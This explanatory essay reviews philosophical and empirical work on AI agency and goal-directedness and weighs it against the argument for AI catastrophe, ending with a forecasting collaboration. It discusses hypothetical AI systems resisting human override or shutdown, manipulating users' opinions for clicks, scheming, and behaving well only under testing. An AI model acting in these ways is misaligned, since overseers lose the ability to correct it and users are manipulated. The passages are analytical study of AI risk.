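"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" compares how well a system's behaviour is explained by goals and by fixed rules. It tests this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, it follows a rule, such as going straight until it meets a wall and then turning left. With 24 possible situations and four moves in each, there are about 280 trillion possible rules. If it is an agent, it heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. Suppose it takes a path that has a probability of 1 in 1,000 for an agent and 1 in 9,000 for a device. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability that it is an agent is now 90%. A falling stone is a device, because someone who says that it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola.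 A thermostat is on the borderline, since "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room at 20°" are about equally simple.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. In one example, a mouse starts on the middle square of three. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the cheese is then moved so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse switches to the left once it has had time to learn this, it was going right in order to get cheese. A rock that happens to block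 a pipe isn't an agent, because it won't move if somebody widens the pipe.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks that whether a system is an agent depends on how it came to behave as it does. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he requires an agent to have learned to produce its outputs through a process sensitive to their instrumental value, meaning their usefulness for getting good results later. AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, is not an agent by this test, because it learned from the correct label for each picture and its answers had no effect on which picture came next. A program that learned Atari games from the score is an agent, because it could learn to make a move that earns nothing now but leads to a high score later. Language models that have only learned to predict the next word fail the test for the same reason as AlexNet.

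Two other accounts rate systems on several dimensions instead of asking only whether they are agents. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* uses goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (the ability to affect the world directly), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons the system can reflect on). On this account, a system needs at least minimal goal-directedness to be an agent, but one agent can rate higher than another on some dimensions and lower on others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each from 0 to 5.

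The table applies all seven accounts to four systems.

| Account | Thermostat | Chess engine | Chatbot answering one question | Coding system working for a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns observations into actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model using tools in a loop | No | No | No | Yes |
| Easier to predict from a goal than from a rule | Borderline | Yes | Hard to tell from one answer | Probably |
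| Would change its policy if its actions had different effects | No, unless we include its designers | Only if it can take in new rules | Perhaps, if the user mentions the change | Yes, if it notices the change |
| Learned to act for the sake of later results | No | Yes if it learned by playing; no if programmers supplied its method | No if it only learned to predict text; otherwise depends on its training | Yes, if it learned from long tasks |
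| Five-part profile | Minimal goal-directedness at most | Goal-directed, with some planning | Minimally goal-directed, without autonomy or efficacy | Goal-directed, with planning and efficacy; intentionality doubtful |
| Levels of autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality | 1, 3, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | At least 3, 3, 4, 3 |

In the last row, the chess engine, chatbot and coding system have the levels that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave to AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 with tools. They didn't rate a thermostat, but their scales imply the levels shown for it. A thermostat gets the same efficacy level as Claude 3.5 because it has a small effect on the physical world, while Claude mostly affects the world through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the levels as rough guides, and this result shows why a single level shouldn't be given much weight.

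### Disagreements between the definitions

Kenton and colleagues disagree with Butlin about whether a system that has finished learning is an agent. Developers often train a system by reinforcement and then freeze it. Kenton and colleagues say that the frozen system generally isn't an agent, because it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, although the system together with its training process is one. Butlin says that the frozen system is still an agent, because its past learning explains what it does. Both sides agree about whether the system still adapts and how it got its habits, so their dispute is verbal and clarifying "agent" dissolves it. Kenton and colleagues use the word to find systems that could be dangerous, while Butlin uses it to identify things that have goals they can fail to meet.

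Kenton and colleagues also criticise the calculation that Orseau and colleagues proposed, because it relies only on what a system actually does. They worry that it could classify the rock in the pipe as an agent that wants to stop the water. This example is weak, since "it stays where it is" is about as simple as a rule can be. A better one comes from Butlin, in which a programmer trains a program to copy every move of a game-playing program that learned by reinforcement and was then frozen. The copy and the original behave identically, so Orseau and colleagues would give both the same probability of being an agent. For Butlin only the original is an agent, and for Kenton and colleagues neither is. All of them can agree about what both programs will do and how each came about, so these disputes are verbal too. They would have a substantive and more useful dispute if they disagreed about how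 well watching a system in normal conditions predicts what it will do in new ones.

Dung rates the efficacy of chatbots lower than Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do. Dung says that language models without added tools lack even minimal efficacy, because a person has to act on what they write. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 at level 2, because its answers can influence what people think and decide. All three know that ChatGPT affects the world through its readers. They disagree only about whether the word "efficacy" covers that influence, so clarifying the word would end the dispute.

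People also disagree about what it takes for an AI system to act for reasons. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead may reasonably count as acting for reasons. Dung replies that this is only a demanding kind of goal-directedness, and that acting for reasons may also require a system to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. According to Dung, Butlin grants that philosophers often mean something more demanding by "acting for reasons". The two could settle this by agreeing on a meaning, without either changing his mind about any machine.

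### Which properties the catastrophe argument needs

These disputes don't matter for AI risk, because the four steps of the argument for catastrophe depend on different properties, not on any one of the definitions.

Step 1, that people build very capable systems, requires skill across many domains but no agency, so Karnofsky's tool could satisfy it. Step 2, that the systems are agents with goals, requires them to choose actions for their later effects and to keep doing so over a long and varied task. Turning observations into actions is not enough, since a thermostat does that too. Step 3, that the systems' goals differ from ours, requires their aims to depend on something besides their instructions. For example, the systems might pick up an aim in training that their designers never intended, which Dung counts as a mark of high autonomy.

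Step 4, that humans lose control, depends most on the property that Kenton and colleagues use to define an agent. They analyse a case in which a person can override a system's decisions. A system that chose the best policy for its goal would generally take into account how the overriding works. If it would do better without being overridden, and has some way to prevent that, it has a reason to do so. A thermostat never has such a reason, because its rule would stay the same even if its switch did something different. The system also needs some way to affect the world, but it might do that through people, so showing that a system only produces text doesn't rule out danger.

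For example, a system that recommends articles or videos only makes suggestions, so it looks like a tool by Karnofsky's definition. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to make such systems safer by rewarding them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of the user's real clicks. If developers build that model from records of what past users clicked, it will reflect how recommendations change people's opinions. The system may then learn to change opinions in whatever direction brings more predicted clicks. We could test for this without settling whether the system is a tool, by checking whether its suggestions would change if people's opinions responded to them differently.

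The argument doesn't require a system to be conscious or to reflect on its reasons, so denying that AI systems are conscious or reflective doesn't refute it. Calling a product an agent doesn't support the argument either if the product just follows a fixed list of steps.

### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

So far the disputes over definitions have mostly turned out to be verbal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) might seem to make every dispute over agency verbal. It starts from a common definition with four conditions: an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. The paper argues that each condition requires us to make a choice before we can tell whether a system meets it, and it calls the four choices together a reference frame.

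People can disagree over whether an AI is an agent because they make different choices about four things. The first is where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the world. The second is which causes to consider. If we ignore the wrecking ball that knocks over a wall, the wall counts as the source of its own fall. The third is what counts as a meaningful goal. Without some restriction, we could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° has the goal of setting the room to 20°, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. The fourth is which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A program that always makes the same move in the same position responds to the position but never changes its rule, so whether it adapts depends on which kind of change we require.

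The coding system in the table shows how this can cause a verbal dispute. If we draw the boundary around the model's weights, the system doesn't adapt, because the weights stay the same all day. If we also include the notes it keeps and the test results it reads, it adapts every few minutes. Two engineers who draw the boundary differently could disagree about whether the system is an agent while agreeing about everything it will do.

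Some disputes over agency are not merely verbal, even if agency depends on a frame of reference. Speed depends on one too. A passenger sitting on a moving train is stationary relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform, so two people who disagree about whether she is moving may only have different frames in mind. But if both mean relative to the platform, and one says 80 kilometres an hour and the other 120, at least one of them is wrong. Similarly, two engineers who both include the notes and test results in their frame can still disagree about whether the coding system would look for another way in if someone revoked its password. They can find out by revoking it in a test. If agency is frame-dependent, people only need to state which frame they are using, and many arguments about AI would go better if they did.

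Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of frame arbitrary. Their examples show that several frames are often available, but not that all of them are equally good for a given purpose. Kenton and colleagues agree that finding an agent depends on which variables we include, but they describe a case where one way of modelling a system gives the wrong answer. In a common design for reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions using reward predictions from a "critic". If we treat only the critic as an agent, we will wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world. Someone worried about losing control of an AI has a good reason to reject that frame. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that one principle might be to choose the one that predicts or explains the most.

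*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency is frame-dependent, it is a property of someone's perspective and not an objective feature of a system. It proposes dividing systems into three ordered classes by how they process information, with agency possible only in the highest. The dispute is partly verbal. If "objective" means having a definite answer once we state the frame, agency can be both objective and frame-dependent, as speed is. If it means having an answer that needs no frame, the two papers still disagree about whether agency is objective.

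*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) argues that agency is a genuine kind of thing with an essential property, the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. If that is true, one definition of agency could be right, and two people who agree about everything a system does could still really disagree about whether it is an agent. But they don't need to settle that to assess the argument for catastrophe, because they can ask directly whether the system models the results of its actions, changes course when those results change, and can act without anyone's approval.

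## Do AI systems have goals, and in what sense does the risk argument need them to?

Chess players sometimes say that a chess engine wants to win. Some mean only that it keeps finding winning moves, while others have something more in mind. People who say that AI systems have goals differ in the same way. This affects two steps of the argument for catastrophe, since step 2 is that very capable systems have goals and step 3 is that those goals differ from ours. "Goal" has at least four senses:

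- A *fitted goal* is a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a score, under which the system's behaviour gets the highest score available.
- A *predictive goal* is an outcome that helps us predict the system if we assume that it will do whatever brings the outcome about. This is the sense that goes with Dennett's intentional stance.
- A *causal goal* is a state inside the system that represents an outcome and makes the system act to bring it about.
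- A *felt goal* is a conscious desire, like a thirsty person's desire for water.

A chess engine has a fitted goal, as everything does. During a game it also has a predictive goal, because assuming that it will look for checkmate lets us predict that it won't give its queen away for nothing. If it chooses each move by estimating its chance of winning from the positions it could reach and picking the best one, it arguably has a causal goal too. Hardly anyone thinks it has a felt goal.

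Since the argument for catastrophe doesn't require a system to be conscious, it doesn't need felt goals. It does need more than fitted goals.

### Every behaviour maximises something

People who expect advanced AI to pursue goals have often relied on coherence arguments, which aim to show that a rational agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility, the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Priya prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap a drink for one she prefers. If she starts with tea, somebody can sell her the juice, then the coffee, then the tea again, leaving her with the same drink and three pennies fewer. We shouldn't expect to catch an agent much cleverer than us in a mistake like this, so we should expect it to look like a maximiser of expected utility. Many people think that a powerful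 maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function would be disastrous.

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, replied that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let *h* be the whole history of the universe so far and *a* an action. Then define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would in fact take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 if it wouldn't.

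The system scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour can score higher. Shah's examples include a robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise expected utility in this sense, and nobody can exploit either of them. Even Priya may have nothing to correct, if she values an afternoon of swapping drinks. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back also ends up where she started with less money, but she may have wanted a holiday.

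The fact that a system maximises some utility function therefore doesn't show that it is dangerous, or even that it pursues anything. A small error in such a function needn't be disastrous either. If the only error is that one history in which Shah stubs his toe gets a 1 instead of a 0, the only harm is that he stubs his toe. The familiar worry is about functions that are wrong about something general, such as whether people care if their experiences are real. A system that maximised one of those would already be pursuing a goal in a stronger sense.

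Shah still expects a system with a utility function explicitly written into it to pursue goals most of the time, because a function that somebody can write down is probably simple. He also agrees that nobody would build a highly intelligent machine that only twitches. But that is a fact about what people want to build, which a theorem about rationality can't establish.

*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) attacks the theorems themselves, denying that anyone has proved that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to choose strategies worse than some available alternative. Shah's objection works even if the theorems are sound. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that an agent's utility function can cover its own actions as well as the state of the world. For example, a trading program might value both making a profit and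 never misleading a customer. The post claims that, in theory, agents with preferences over actions can be arbitrarily competitive.

An argument that goes from "it will maximise some utility function" to "it will pursue its goal at our expense" therefore equivocates, because the first claim is about a fitted goal and the second needs at least a predictive one.

### Does pressure towards coherence produce goals?

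In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace asks whether Shah and the people he criticises merely mean different things by "goal-directed". She concludes that they don't, because they disagree about whether coherence gives us a reason to expect danger from AI. She then argues that Shah asked the wrong question, because coherence could make some behaviours much more likely than others even though, as he showed, it doesn't rule any out.

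Her argument depends on distinguishing what a system does from what goes on inside it. For example, suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple are happy where they are, while the other haven't set off because they can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. An observer sees two stationary cars, but only the second couple have a reason to change what they are doing, and they will probably drive away eventually.

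Grace applies this to a shopping assistant. It signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes $1 off for going only in the evening. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence, or that it likes prices with large prime factors. But suppose it actually favours better memberships and lower bills, and weighs them inconsistently from one decision to the next. Then the assistant, or whoever maintains it, has a reason to correct the inconsistency. The corrected version will most likely be better at buying gym memberships, and is very unlikely to favour prices with large prime factors. It will also waste less and so achieve more, as a company does when it stops replacing its chief executive with someone who has the opposite plan.

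Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. People still have inconsistent preferences after hundreds of thousands of years, and the pressure doesn't obviously apply to a system that has nothing like preferences. She also accepts that somebody could deliberately build a coherent machine that only twitches. Shah had set aside the question of what people are likely to build. Once they distinguish what is compatible with coherence from what coherence makes likely, their dispute is about how strongly training and competition favour systems that steer towards outcomes.

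In a 2022 essay on weaknesses in the case for AI risk, Grace distinguished weak from strong goal-directedness. Companies have good reasons to want weakly goal-directed systems, which get tasks done and adapt when something goes wrong. The argument for catastrophe relies on something closer to the strong kind, in which a system consistently pushes the world towards one outcome and gives up anything else for it. For example, a weakly goal-directed office manager would find a new stationery supplier when the old one closes, but wouldn't buy up paper mills to guarantee the supply. If economic pressure produces only weakly goal-directed systems, the race to build "goal-directed" AI doesn't support step 4 of the argument, in which humans lose control.

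A defender of the argument could reply that training will push systems from having goals in the weak sense to having them in the strong sense, or that goals in the weak sense are dangerous enough in a system much more capable than we are. Either reply is a claim about how AI systems will develop, and needs evidence. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, reaches a similar conclusion about arguments from expected utility: knowing what sort of goals, if any, an AI is likely to develop may sometimes matter more than having a formal model of how it makes decisions.

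### Scoring a mouse

If goals come in degrees, it would help to measure them. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure of predictive goals, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The idea is to find out how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues some outcome than by guessing at random. It works as follows:

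1. Choose the decisions to study and a utility function that the system might be maximising.
2. For each level of success that is possible, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as it can be. This gives a set of model policies that range from hopeless to perfect and assume nothing about the system except how well it does.
3. Find the model policy that best predicts what the system actually does.
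4. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that treats every option as equally likely.

In symbols,

MEG = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( ln *m*(*d* | *o*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

where *m* is one of the model policies, *d* is the option the system chooses, *o* is what it observes beforehand, and *n* is the number of options. The sum covers all of the system's decisions, and E is the average over what it really does. Because the logarithms are natural ones, the result is in units called nats.

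In the simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it or away from it. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model policy also does so 80% of the time. The average log probability of the mouse's choices under that model is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Under random guessing it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference between the two, 0.19.

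| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Accuracy of the best model | Accuracy of guessing | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

The last row is correct because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that always takes it. MacDermott and colleagues want to know how likely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident, and they note that anyone who dislikes this result can give avoidance a negative score.

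Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, and a system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect. The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions. One choice between two options can yield at most 0.69 nats, while ten such choices can yield up to 6.93. A coding system might therefore outscore a mouse just because it has made more decisions, so the scores aren't a reliable way to rank different systems.

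MEG also shows how to avoid Shah's trick. If we allow utility functions over a system's own actions, any system that behaves predictably, including the twitching robot, gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues prevent this by scoring behaviour against outcomes in the world, such as who has the cheese. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little.

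The measure has serious practical limits. Researchers have to be able to run other policies in the same environment, and the calculation may be infeasible for anything complicated. More importantly for AI risk, a score applies only to the circumstances in which researchers measured it. A system that appears to have the goal of following instructions in every test might have a different goal that happened to require following them there.

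### Trying hard and doing well

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time might be doing its best with a poor sense of smell, or it might have an excellent nose and not be very interested in cheese. MEG gives it 0.19 either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to tell the two apart. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

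(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

A mouse that chose at random would get the cheese half the time. If our mouse gets it 80% of the time, and its sense of smell allows no better, its goal-directedness is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1. If its sense of smell is good enough to find the cheese every time, but it still gets it only 80% of the time, its goal-directedness is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

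The two measures can rank animals in opposite orders. Suppose a second mouse has a perfect sense of smell, unlike the mouse with the poor nose, and finds the cheese 90% of the time. The second mouse scores higher than the first on MEG (0.37 against 0.19) but lower on Everitt's formula (0.8 against 1). Two researchers could therefore disagree about which mouse is more goal-directed while agreeing about what each mouse does and how well it can smell. Their dispute would be verbal, and saying which measure they meant would end it.

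To apply the formula to language models, Everitt and colleagues needed to know what the models could do. They used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error, typically about 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate a block's height. The researchers used its errors in that test to simulate how tall its towers would be if it estimated heights equally well in the main task. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the model's towers averaged 16, and full use of its ability would give 17, its goal-directedness would be 0.5.

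They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when height estimation was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could carry out building instructions almost perfectly when that was their only task, but built no better than other models when they also had to plan. They therefore scored lower on goal-directedness than on skill.

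The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, and in a similar order on a test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. This is some evidence that the formula captures a lasting trait of a model. But those models are much weaker than today's, and block-stacking is a narrow test. The researchers couldn't include reasoning models because these kept making up the environment's replies.

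A model that skips measurements may also score low because it is pursuing another goal, since developers train models to be brief and finish promptly. Everitt and colleagues measured only how hard the models worked towards the goal in the prompt. Step 3 of the argument is about goals that nobody gave the system, and a system could score 1 on every task without having any such goals.

### Looking for the goal inside

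A causal goal is a state inside a system, so behaviour alone can't establish that a system has one. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both behaviour and internal states in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move one step at a time towards a goal square in mazes drawn as text grids, 7 to 15 squares wide. The model could see the whole grid.

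The model's moves were less accurate in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key on 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. Assuming that the model is heading for the goal square therefore predicts its behaviour well, but not perfectly.

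Next, the researchers trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity. One probe reconstructed the maze, labelling about 70% of the squares correctly. Its maps were vague about walls but usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the reconstructed map. If the map shows what the model took the maze to look like, many of its mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the maze.

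The figure needs some caution because, with only four possible moves, a wrong move will sometimes fit a wrong map by luck. Overall, the model's moves also matched the real maze more often (about 87%) than the reconstructed one (82.5%). Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they reduced each blurred position to a single square.

Another probe was used to look for plans. Just before the model gave its answer, the probe could predict its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best result for predicting five moves in a row was 7%, from activity recorded before the model had started to reason, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

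These results show that the model carries information about where the goal is, but they are weaker evidence that it has a causal goal, because a model asked to describe the maze would also need to represent the goal square. To show that an internal state steers the model, researchers would have to alter that state and see the model's choices change. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity of a single layer at the places where their probes had read it, the model's choices didn't change. They changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and then only at the words describing the grid or just before the answer.

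### How precise is a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure a system's goals objectively, whether by watching the system or by looking inside it. One of their reasons is that a goal can always be described in more detail, and each added detail makes it a slightly different goal. A mouse that approaches a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its goal may or may not include eating right away. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin.

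We can narrow down which goal a system has by changing its situation. If a mouse runs to cheese, and also runs to bread when we replace the cheese, it wasn't after cheese in particular. Each change distinguishes between some of the possible goals, but we will never get down to exactly one, because somebody can always think of a detail that no test has varied. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar problem in a small simulated world, where they scored how much the goal "reach the target area" helped predict a player's behavior. When they made the area larger, the best player's score fell, because a larger target is easier to hit by accident. When they searched for the most predictive goal instead, the score stayed high. The player always went to the nearest part of the area, so a narrower goal predicted its behavior better than the one it had been given.

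For most purposes, two descriptions of a goal are equally good if they predict the same behaviour wherever it matters. The difficulty is worse in step 3. "Do what the user asks" and "get a high rating from the user" may both fit everything a system has done so far, and predict different behaviour only when it finds a way to alter its ratings. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that how finely a goal is specified can matter a great deal, and that no finite set of tests settles this completely. This is a good reason to test systems in more varied situations, especially ones where the candidate goals would lead to different actions, but it doesn't show that all the candidates are equally correct.

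Their stranger examples are weaker objections to MEG. If there is no cheese in the cage, a mouse looking for cheese behaves like a mouse wandering about. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. MEG is zero when the mouse's choices make no difference, which is sensible as a measure of how much evidence we have for a goal. MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't mean that there isn't one, and we would need to put cheese in the cage to find out whether the mouse wants it.

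When two mice each have to guess what the other will do, working out the best policy quickly becomes infeasible, and without that policy we can't say how close either mouse came to it. The existing measures may therefore be least useful for AI systems that work alongside people or other AI systems, which are increasingly common and which we most need to measure.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, but the experiment shows only that one way of looking inside a network doesn't work. Sorting points into two groups is hardly pursuing an outcome, and the maze study read a model's activity while it was working, not its raw weights.

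Rajcic and Søgaard agree with MacDermott and colleagues that a score depends on which outcomes the researcher decides to consider. Their disagreement is therefore partly verbal, like the dispute over whether agency is objective, and clarifying what "objective" means resolves the verbal part.

Rajcic and Søgaard have a more substantive dispute with researchers who hope to find goals inside AI systems. They point to studies of mice in which the brain seems to track the animal's progress through a task without needing to represent the goal. They expect to learn more from watching AI systems interact in realistic simulations than from searching for goals in their internal states. Clarifying the word "goal" would not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about which research will help us predict what AI systems do.

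### Do models really want anything?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares use "want" in a behavioural sense. A system wants an outcome if it reliably acts in ways that bring the outcome about, whether or not it feels anything. Many people understand the word differently and object that a program doesn't really want anything.

*Chess bots do not have goals* (2026) makes the objection about the simplest case, a chess engine. Once training is over, the engine gets no reward for winning. It has no information that the boards it is given come from the same game. If its opponent makes an illegal move, it neither claims victory nor cheats in return, and it never looks for more games to win. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this and add that the engine will still find a way to checkmate against almost any legal defence, which is consistent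 with the post. The dispute over whether the engine wants to win is therefore verbal, and it ends once each side says what it means by "want".

The objection is still useful, because its examples describe what a system would do if it pursued winning more widely. To see what remains in dispute about more capable systems, we can ban "want" and "goal", along with "try", "aim" and "desire". These questions are left:

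- If someone blocks a system's usual way of producing an outcome, will it find another?
- Will it keep steering towards the same outcome in situations unlike any it met in training?
- If someone changes its instructions halfway through, will it sometimes carry on towards the old outcome?
- Will it prevent people from switching it off when being switched off would get in the way?
- Will it do any of this for an outcome that nobody asked it to produce?

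A chess engine finds another way to checkmate when its opponent blocks the first, but only through legal moves on the board. When a door blocked its way, the maze-walking model fetched a key to reach an outcome named in its instructions. Neither result is much evidence about the last three questions, which the argument for catastrophe mainly depends on.

A critic might say that models don't want anything because they aren't conscious, yet agree with Yudkowsky and Soares on every question in the list. This critic disagrees with them only about the word "want" and has given no reason to reject step 2. Another critic might say that models don't want anything because they only play whatever part the prompt suggests. This critic should expect a system to stop pursuing an outcome as soon as the prompt stops suggesting it, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect sufficiently capable systems to keep pursuing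 some outcomes anyway. Even after clarifying "want", the two sides still disagree about the second and third questions, which researchers can test.

Chalmers has recently suggested a more neutral vocabulary for language models. A system has a *quasi-desire* or *quasi-belief* if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding desire or belief. Whether it also has real desires and beliefs, perhaps with feelings attached, is a separate question. This resembles the subscript gambit, with "quasi-" as the subscript. These terms let a critic who cares about consciousness discuss what a model will do without conceding that it has a mind.

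Even with the new words, someone could still doubt that a chess engine has a quasi-desire to win, since a person who wanted to win would surely complain about an illegal move. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the engine has one within the rules of chess. They would then need to say how wide a range of behaviour the interpretation has to fit, and they could use the list of questions above to do so.

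A related dispute concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developers don't share. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on scheming with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. It criticises studies of scheming for similar faults, including a lack of proper controls and a readiness to describe models in terms that suit human minds. The complaint about description is partly verbal, and saying "quasi-desire" might meet some of it, but the complaint about controls is not verbal. If a model misleads people only when the experimenter's prompt has told it to pursue something at all costs, the experiment shows that it follows instructions. To learn whether the model has an aim of its own, researchers would need to run the same test without that instruction.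 Summerfield's group and the researchers they criticise could stop using the word "scheming" and still disagree about what such tests will find.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, also object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables and analogies where it should give evidence. This objection doesn't depend on what "want" means, so clarifying the word wouldn't settle the dispute, which is partly about what could count as evidence. If researchers kept finding that more capable systems stopped pursuing an outcome as soon as someone changed their instructions, that would count against Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares might answer that a system clever enough to be dangerous would also behave well during testing. In that case, the two sides would have to agree on what a test could show before they could learn much from running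 one.

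## What happened when the two sides were given shared definitions?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look together for evidence that would change their minds. Everyone answered the same questions with the same written definitions, so any large disagreement that remained was unlikely to be only about words. The two sides were about equally confident that very capable AI would exist by 2100, but one side thought an AI-caused catastrophe by then was over 150 times as likely as the other side did.

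### How the collaboration worked

The institute had held a forecasting tournament the year before. AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting many kinds of events, gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't taken in the arguments for AI risk. Others thought the experts had spent too long talking to people who agreed with them.

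The follow-up was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran it and published a report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in March 2024 and a paper in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The eleven "sceptics" they recruited were nine superforecasters and two experts, who had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, whom the organisers expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of the concerned group.

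Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also did extra reading and questioned specialists in AI risk.

Two of the definitions they worked with matter most:

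- An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.
- *Powerful AI* is AI that "exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in >95% of economically relevant domains". It counts as having arrived when more than 60% of a panel of economists agree that it has.

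The sceptics' median forecast of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this slight convergence came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The two groups' forecasts never overlapped. At the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

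### Misunderstandings and near-term forecasts

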